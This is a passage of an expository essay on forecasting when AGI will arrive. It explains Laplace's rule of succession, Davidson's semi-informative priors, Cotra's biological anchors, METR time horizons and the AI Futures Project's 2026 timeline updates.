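A conditional mean is always finite for the curves with a ceiling described so far, but it can mislead badly. With the hazard that starts at 10% and halves every year, AGI arrives early or not at all, and the average wait in the futures where it does arrive is 1.9 years. Someone who believed this could correctly say they had a two-year timeline while thinking it 81% likely that AGI would never arrive. Lewis recommends saying which measure one is using and, if the probability that AGI never arrives isn't negligible, stating it next to the date.

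## Forecasts that assume almost no knowledge of AI

The forecaster who gave even odds to hazards of 30% and 1% based each number on a theory about AI. A forecaster can also forecast AGI without any such theory, using only when people started trying to build it, the fact that they have not succeeded, and perhaps how long similar projects took. This method leaves out a lot of evidence because it ignores everything AI can do today, but the forecaster doesn't have to judge how much of the work toward AGI researchers have already done.

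### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, according to someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. The share of past days with a sunrise is 100%, but three sunrises do not justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed that every value of that probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. After *s* successes in *n* trials, this gives

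P(next trial succeeds) = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applied the rule to AGI. He counted one trial a year from 1956, when a summer conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there have been 70 trials and 70 failures, so the chance for 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. If 2027 fails too, the chance for 2028 is 1/73, and so on. Most of the terms cancel when the yearly chances of failure are multiplied together, and the chance that AGI is still missing after *k* more years is

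71/72 × 72/73 × … = 71/(71 + *k*).

The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after 71 years, 90% after 639 and 99% after roughly 7,000.

This curve rises every year and tends to one, but the hazard falls with each failure, as in the earlier mixture of two theories. The eventual certainty comes from Laplace's starting assumption, not from the record. He spread the weight evenly from 0 to 1, which gave none to exactly zero, so a forecaster who adopts the rule has already assumed that AGI is possible.

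In a popular version of the rule, a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*), which is what Laplace's rule gives when each trial is very short. In 2020 one forecaster applied this formula to the 64 years since Dartmouth and got a 25% chance of human-level AGI within 21 years (by about 2041), 50% within 64 (2084) and 75% within 192 (2212).

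The same calculation now starts from 70 years and puts the median date in 2096. Six years without AGI have moved that date twelve years later, because under this rule each year that passes without AGI also adds a year to the expected wait.

Other forecasters objected at the time that the rule makes AGI likelier to arrive in the next three months than in any later three months, although there was good reason to think it was not that close. They also pointed out that the rule puts AI research halfway to every goal it has not yet achieved, from matching a rat's brain to building a vast superintelligence. The forecaster combined the rule with a guess that AGI would probably come between 2028 and 2045 if the machine learning methods of the day were enough.

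Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. Hardly anyone would expect it to last only one more month, because most buildings last much longer. The rule works only when a thing's age is the main evidence about how long it will last.

### Why Davidson replaced Laplace's rule

Applied in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

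After 70 years of failure, the length of a trial hardly matters any more. Monthly trials give a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next decade, compared with 12.3% for yearly trials. The initial optimism still matters, because only the record of failure has tempered it. Using Laplace's rule, Davidson calculated a 20% chance of AGI from 2021 through 2036, which he considered too high.

A reader of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a forum post about Davidson's work, questioned this. The reader noted that one can first rule out AGI through 2028, and that Laplace's rule then gives 8/81, or about 10%, for the rest of the period to 2036. The challenge is fair, and Davidson's own high estimate for 2036 was 18%, not far below the figure Laplace's rule gives without that exclusion.

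Davidson wanted a forecast suited to somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and received one report a year on how many researchers the field had, how much computing power it used, and whether AGI existed yet. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He called this forecast a "semi-informative prior", a starting probability based on common sense and history but not on details of AI research.

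His formula for the chance that the next trial succeeds, after *n* failures, is

1/(*m* + *n*/*v*).

The forecaster has four choices to make:

- The first-trial probability, 1/*m*, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule has one, the imaginary success described above.
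- The starting date fixes how many failures count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or a given increase in researchers or computing power.

Davidson chose *v* by considering how much failures should lower an estimate that starts at 1/100 a year. Fifty failures lower it to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/150 if *v* is 1, and to 1/105 if *v* is 10. He thought the drop to 1/600 was far too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and he mostly used *v* = 1. With *v* = 1, the chance of success in the next *k* trials is *k*/(*m* + *n* + *k* − 1).

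The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the result. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, defining a trial as one calendar year.

| Reference class | What he took from it | First-trial probability | How much it told him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | About 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on a hopeful one | Most |
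| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, of which he expected fewer than one in two decades | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About one in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | Least |

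All four are weak evidence, as he says. The eleven successes leave out the fields that failed, and he had to use his judgment to correct for that. Two revolutions in 10,000 years would suggest a tiny yearly chance, so he assumed that a transformative technology is more likely in years of faster general progress. The mathematical class had the best data, but he doubted that building AGI resembles solving a conjecture. The rate for conjectures also comes from a time when people solved them without AI.

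Davidson settled on a starting yearly chance of between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. With yearly trials from 1956, his best guess gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and the range gives about 1.5% to 9%. The 64 failures up to 2020 had little effect on the central figure, because they lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that decades of failure are a poor reason to think AGI is very unlikely soon. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 5% must either have thought it extremely hard to build from the outset or have other evidence.

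### More trials in a year

A calendar year may be a poor unit of effort for a fast-growing field. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his work, Davidson takes about 4% a year as the normal growth in the number of researchers in a field, and counts each 4% increase as one trial. The number of AI researchers was growing at about 11% a year, so AI research completed more than two and a half trials a year.

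With his more exact figure of 4.3% for normal growth, about 164 trials had failed by 2020 and 41 more would take place by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 41/(300 + 164 + 40), or 8%, twice the result for calendar years. The chance per trial is lower because more trials have failed, but the larger number of trials still to come more than makes up for this.

If the field had always grown at the same rate, faster growth could raise the probability only so far, because it would multiply the past failures as well as the future chances. In 2020, 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 were still ahead, so even an enormous number of trials a year could not raise the probability above 16/80, or 20%. The probability can exceed this limit only if growth speeds up or the forecaster ignores the early failures.

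Both can happen if trials depend on computing power. Davidson considered how much computation went into the largest AI system to date. Researchers at OpenAI had found that the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, which means it halved about five and a half times. If total research effort doubled once in that time, then 1% more research was worth about 5% more computation, and a 20% increase in computation counts as one trial.

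He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036 and spending on the largest training run to grow from $4.6 million in 2020 to between $100 million and $100 billion. He averaged the results with others that drew on Ajeya Cotra's work on biological anchors and were based on the computation in a human brain and in evolution.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
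|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are probabilities of AGI by 2036. In the last column, failures count only from about 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Counting failures from much earlier matters less than one might expect, because technology advanced very slowly for most of history. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC and every year is an equal trial, the probability falls to about 0.2%. But when Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability stayed between about 1% and 7%.

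### How the definition of a trial shapes the curve

Davidson measures trials by percentage increases in research effort, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This reflects the belief that the effort AGI requires is uncertain by several powers of ten. If each researcher-year were an equal trial instead, a growing field would make more trials every year, and the hazard would not fall in the long run.

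With 11% growth, the hazard in that version climbs to about 10% a year and stays there. Turchin's model produced the same logistic curve when the link between computing power and risk was unknown. The probability of AGI rises from 50% to 99% in about 44 years. If percentage increases count as the trials, as Davidson prefers, and growth stays at 11%, the same rise takes more than 11,000 years. He rejected the logistic version partly because, after a thousand years of growing effort without success, it would still give AGI the same chance of arriving the following year. That is a good reason to distrust it over a millennium, but it is much harder to say which version is right over a few decades.

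No field can keep growing at 11% for long, since everyone alive would soon be an AI researcher. Davidson calculated what happens if research grows at the normal 4.3% until 2100 and the number of researchers then stays constant. Each further 1% of total effort takes longer than the last, so trials become rarer. The probability that AGI still has not arrived is 52% after 5,000 years of effort and 41% after 1.2 million years. With yearly trials, it would be 6% after 5,000 years. The probability of AGI still tends to one, but too slowly to matter in practice. The calculation covers only human researchers and would need redoing if AI took over much of the research.

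### The combined forecast

Davidson gave each definition a starting weight, then shifted weight away from those under which AGI would probably have arrived before 2020. He also gave some weight to AGI being impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
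| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the central forecast reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% only after 2100.

If a forecaster thinks AGI may be impossible, their forecast can never exceed the probability that it is possible, and that probability falls with every failure to build it. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible. If their first-trial probability, assuming AGI is possible, was 1/300, the chance of impossibility had risen to 23% by 2020. If it was 1/10, the chance of impossibility had risen to 67%, because a task that easy should have been finished long before. The forecaster who started at 1/10 would then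 give only a 6% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 18% if they had never considered impossibility. Past a certain point, raising the first-trial probability lowers today's forecast.

### What the method can say now

Davidson's framework treats AGI as something that could arrive on any trial, including the first, but researchers presumably have to solve several problems before they can build it. He tested the effect of requiring several independent achievements while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century of research the same. The hazard then starts very low, rises for some decades and eventually declines. With yearly trials, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% if one achievement is required, 5.4% if two are required and 6.9% if a hundred are required.

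The results are so similar because he assumed nothing about how many of the achievements were still missing. A forecaster who knows how many are missing gets a very different answer. If researchers had pursued three of them without success since 1956, for example, the probability by 2036 would be only 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2 for each achievement. So the agreement between the models is reassuring only to someone who has no idea how far AI has come.

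The same ignorance makes the near-term probabilities too high, as Davidson acknowledges. In 2021 it was obvious that AGI would not arrive within months, yet his formula gave the next trial a higher chance of success than any later one. Fallenstein and Mennen avoided this problem in 2013 by forecasting when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained. That insight might come at any time, so giving it the highest hazard today does no harm.

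They based their Pareto curve partly on dimensional analysis, an argument from units of measurement. Someone who knows only how long the search has gone on has no other length of time to compare it with. So the chance that the search will last twice as long should be the same whether it has gone on for ten years or a hundred, and only a Pareto curve has that property.

It is not clear whether their event has happened. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree so widely about an intelligence explosion that they evidently do not share a clear idea of what remains to be done. But both reason from measurements of AI systems that did not exist in 2013, and a curve based on elapsed time is much less useful once a field has such measurements. Davidson himself says it would be pointless to use his method to forecast the next iPhone's release if Apple had already announced the date, and that extrapolation is better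 when progress towards a goal is steady and measurable, as it has been for the number of transistors on a chip.

His method also uses very little of what has happened since. When he assumed no AGI by the end of 2025, his central probability for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, mostly because five of the sixteen years were gone. The forecaster in isolation would have made that revision without knowing what AI had learned to do in those five years. The only result this forecaster is told is that AGI has not been built, and even that is now in dispute, since the *Nature* article argues that AGI exists.

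None of this invalidates Davidson's figures, because he meant them as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence, not as a final forecast. He said his overall view would also give weight to estimates of the computation AGI requires and to the opinions of machine learning researchers. He proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for later work, so the method has no track record.

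By Bayes' theorem, raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 50% takes evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. AI's recent results in mathematics and programming may be that strong, if they would have been unlikely had AGI been further away. They may also be much weaker evidence, if AI can get this far and still lack something that takes decades to find. Deciding between these requires the knowledge of AI that the method leaves out.

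## From measured trends to arrival dates

Every forecast from a trend, like Kurzweil's, combines a growing quantity with a threshold at which the forecaster assumes that AGI will exist. If the quantity has to double *k* more times and each doubling takes *d* months, then AGI is

T = *k* × *d*

months away. A forecaster who knew both numbers exactly would give AGI no chance before that date and 100% after it. The jump turns into a curve because nobody knows either number.

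Suppose that the quantity doubles every six months, and that the estimate of the threshold is a bell curve centered ten doublings away, with a standard deviation of three doublings. The cumulative probability on any date is the chance that the quantity has reached the threshold by then. It rises slowly at first, because the threshold is unlikely to be so low. It rises fastest as the quantity passes the most likely thresholds, then flattens because the threshold is unlikely to be much higher. The second column of this table shows the resulting S-shape.

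| Years from now | Only the threshold is uncertain | The doubling time is uncertain too | Growth stops after six years | 20% chance that no amount is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | 98% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 98% | 75% | 80% |

The third column gives equal weight to doubling times of four, six and twelve months. This leaves the median unchanged, but the curve takes years longer to reach high probabilities. In the last two columns, the curve never gets near 100%. A curve approaches 100% only if the threshold is finite and growth lasts long enough to reach it. A forecaster who extends a straight line through past data to a chosen level assumes both.

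### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra produced the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020, when she worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI using the amount of computation needed to train a single system, counted in elementary arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how much would be enough, so she based her estimates on biology, which provides the only working example of general intelligence.

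A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person of about 30 has lived for a billion seconds, so Cotra's "lifetime anchor" is 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history leading to humans performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She placed four anchors between these two, one based on the size of the human genome and three based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Those three differed in how long the network runs before it gets feedback on an action, since slower feedback increases the computation needed for training.

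She gave the three neural-network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the lifetime anchor 5%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. Each anchor was a bell curve over powers of ten of computation, so together they gave a probability that any particular amount would suffice. To turn amounts into dates, she forecast the largest training run that anyone could afford each year, based on the price of computation, the growth in spending and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the amount required. Her median date was around 2050.

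The range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ spans about 56 doublings, so crossing it would take more than half a century even if the available computation doubled every year. Cotra left 10% of the probability outside her anchors, so no amount of computation within them could take the probability above 90%.

Training runs passed the lifetime anchor's central figure within about two years, and transformative AI did not follow. This made the lowest thresholds somewhat less likely but gave little evidence about the others. The method's larger weakness was that it hardly took into account what AI could do. A forecaster could watch models progress from writing bad verse to writing software without learning which anchor was right. Later forecasters therefore looked for a quantity that measures ability.

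### METR's time horizons

The most influential such measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. It then has an AI attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon as the time at which it crosses 80%.

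METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that revision, at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours. Horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but the doubling time falls to 131 days if the trend is measured from 2023 and to 89 days if it is measured from 2024.

The choice of starting year greatly affects a long extrapolation. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so going from a horizon of one hour to one working year takes 11 doublings. At the three rates, this would take 5.9, 3.9 and 2.7 years. The choice of tasks also matters. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, which adds about a year to the 3.9-year estimate.

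METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and reports that some abilities have kept improving exponentially.

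By then, the best models had exceeded the range of the older scale. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

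Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in late November with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but at four months per doubling, that would shift the forecast date by less than five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still change more if METR's stronger experts did the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then take an ordinary expert longer than the data suggest. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

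Relating the tasks to a job is much harder. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and most can be scored by computer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that for programming tasks whose results are especially easy to check, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's set. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. At four months per doubling, the first gap equals about 17 months of progress and the second four to six. A forecaster who applies the horizon for one kind of work to another can therefore be off by nearly two years.

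A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an employee. Someone has to find which half of the work is wrong, and for a task that takes weeks, checking may take nearly as much work as doing it. Automation forecasters tend to use the 80% horizon for this reason, although it is more sensitive to how METR fits the curve. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, but was very unsure of both figures.

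Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would have to decide which time horizon amounts to AGI, and there may be no such number. People can carry on with a project for decades. If an AI were as reliable as a person on tasks of every length, its success rate might never fall to 50%. Its horizon would then be infinite, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches.

A trend that speeds up can reach an infinite horizon in a finite time. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The 11 doublings to a one-year horizon take about 27 months, instead of 44 at a constant pace, and an infinite horizon arrives about a year later. Two forecasters can agree on every measurement so far, yet one predicts an infinite horizon in 40 months and the other predicts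 it will never arrive, because only the first expects the doublings to get slightly faster.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so a model's score does not depend on a single test that later models will max out. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the frontier score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

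The scale has no point at which AGI begins, so forecasters have to find something else that rises with the index and has a more meaningful threshold. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that led the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

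### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use both measures in a larger model. They simulate the growth of "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and include AI speeding up the research that increases it. They forecast the Automated Coder first, then build on that to forecast more general systems. Their forecast has the same form as Cotra's, but they set the threshold by extrapolating what AI can do instead of by analogy with the brain.

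Until the summer of 2026, they used METR's horizons for this. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut Kokotajlo's estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The first change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Overall, his median date became more than a year earlier.

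Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that such an easily revised number is a weak basis. They doubt that any finite horizon marks the arrival of an Automated Coder, and they report strong disagreement about how much the trend should accelerate. In August they therefore added two other ways to set the threshold, or "anchors", which they combine with time horizon in a weighted mixture.

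One measured trend is the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extrapolates this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder. Its median estimate is that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold, because the group expects a slowdown. At those rates, a tenfold error in the revenue guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue is useful because accountants record it, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, neither of which is strong evidence of whether AI can replace engineers.

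The anchor they trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract one and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians for the simple version are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19:

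log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The next table assumes uplift today is 2 and shows how the wait, in months, changes with the other two choices.

| Doubling time | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 32 | Threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 11 | 15 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 months | 16 | 21 | 25 | 33 |
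| 10 months | 32 | 42 | 50 | 66 |

The threshold of 32 is the full model's median. The authors think the true value is a little lower, because AI can also do coding tasks by less efficient methods than a person would use. The difference has little effect on the arrival date. Raising the threshold fivefold, from 20 to 100, delays the date by only a year at Kokotajlo's doubling time. Doubling the doubling time delays it by 21 months, into 2030.

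The doubling time is also the shakiest of the three inputs. It comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, which would mean a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about three and a half months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo raises it to five months in deference to colleagues who think progress is slower. The two surveys also differ somewhat, since 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and 4 was a geometric mean.

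Uplift today is uncertain too. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. If uplift were 1.04, the threshold would be almost nine doublings away and the date would be spring 2030. If it were 4, as Anthropic's employees thought, the date would be September 2027.

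The full model replaces the fixed doubling time with an account of which coding tasks AI can do. The share of tasks that AI has automated follows a logistic curve in capability, which levels off above 100%. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some important tasks and an Automated Coder would never arrive, which the modellers consider unrealistic. They may well be right, but setting the limit above 100% repeats the assumption from the start of this section that the threshold is finite, and no amount of data on uplift at 2 can test that assumption.

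All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would give, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the parameters for each anchor. They concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own values for it. The anchors also differ only in how they set the threshold. They all use the same projection of computing power and research, so if that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early.

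### How the modellers adjust their results

None of the three publishes the model's output unchanged. Each gives an overall forecast that allows for what the model leaves out, on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. These were the dates for an Automated Coder in August 2026:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
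| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors agree to within months on the earliest plausible date, but differ by 40 years on the date by which they are 90% sure. The long upper tails partly reflect an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and human labour, as the AI Futures Project told a reader, but much of the difference comes from how much each author trusts the model.

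Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, which almost doubles the chance that there is still no Automated Coder in January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%. One of his reasons was that poor judgment or misalignment might hold AI back even as its technical skill keeps improving, in which case the uplift trend would slow before it reached the threshold. He also saw reasons for higher probabilities, such as his expectation that companies will spend more on AI than the model assumed.

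Eli Lifland forecasts a later date than the model does, to allow for its unknown mistakes and for data that may be harder to produce than it assumes. The group's previous model gave him a reason to trust this adjustment. It put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in December 2028. Lifland had said 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 was the better forecast.

Yet progress has also sometimes come sooner than expected. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated current trends to the end of 2026. Looking back in October, he found that progress had been faster than he had projected (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The possibility of unknown errors is a good reason to widen a forecast at both ends, but a weaker reason to move the median later, unless the forecaster also has some idea which way the errors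 will go.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after the August forecasts, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The AI Futures Project concluded from these two figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to 2 raised to the power 0.8.

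Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

The update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, focuses on the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would choose its automated researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would likely happen in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that a system better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That is a stricter standard than AGI, so their probability of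 AGI by then should be at least as high.

They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | When it puts a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that researchers report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
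| Extend the growth in software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Davidson, in which better software alone sustains explosive progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method takes the old model, simulates many possible futures, and keeps only those in which AI's contribution in November 2026 is a factor of about 1.7. The median arrival date in those futures is February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the dates later, because the remaining futures have slower growth.

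This is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model is sound. But when a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, the observation is also evidence that the model is wrong. In that case, the few modeled futures that fit the observation may not be a good guide either. The paper considers possible explanations, including different parameters and changes to the model's structure, but reaches no firm conclusion.

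The observed acceleration is itself rather uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3. Different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for the same share of it, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily judge which figure is best because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

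Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepted the direction of the update but put the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned that small changes in an exponential's acceleration can change the date dramatically. He also thought that many people were only just catching up with evidence available for months.

A more specific doubt concerns research taste, on which the first method depends. The preliminary results Halstead cited, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, came from tasks with verifiable answers. METR's November tasks included some without verifiable answers. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could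 fully automate AI research. If taste is improving more slowly on open-ended problems than on verifiable ones, a trend line through the verifiable results will reach the threshold too soon.

Karthik Tadepalli, whose explainer largely confirmed METR's findings, grew uneasy with the conclusions people drew from them. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They expect that step to require data from other fields, which a company can't generate by running more experiments on its own computers. The AI Futures Model treats the step as one more milestone of AI research, so faster AI research brings it closer. On the sceptics' view, a SAR could arrive in 2027 and AGI could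 still be delayed by the time it takes to gather evidence from hospitals, factories and courtrooms.

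## Whether the yearly chance peaks and then falls

Forecasts based on a trend assume that the trend will continue. Computing power, the input to AI that has grown the most, cannot keep growing at its present pace for many more years, so some forecasters conclude that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now and will drop after about 2030.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, gave one version of the argument in an interview that Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Nobody knows how much computation AGI requires, but one can set rough limits. It would be surprising if a tiny fraction of an insect's brain were enough, or if researchers could do no better than a brute-force rerun of evolution. Shulman spread his probability fairly evenly over the many powers of ten between these limits, with similar weight on 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations. The chance of AGI in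 a given year then depends on how much of the range the field crosses that year.

By Shulman's account, the computation used in machine learning has grown by more than 20 powers of ten since the early 1950s. Slightly more than half of that growth took until 2010, and the rest took little more than a decade. Because each power of ten now took about a quarter as long as before, Shulman saw "a very elevated chance of AI per year". He expected the current expansion to cover about half of the remaining range of computation in roughly ten years, so he put about half of his probability in that period, assuming people ever build AGI.

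Suppose that twelve powers of ten remain and that computing power grows fourfold a year, which is 0.6 powers of ten. The hazard starts at 0.6/12, or 5%. After ten years without AGI, only six powers of ten are left, so the same growth gives a hazard of 10%. If growth then slows to 1.4-fold a year, or 0.146 powers of ten, the hazard drops to 2.4%. It then rises again as the remaining range shrinks, but takes about 20 years to double.

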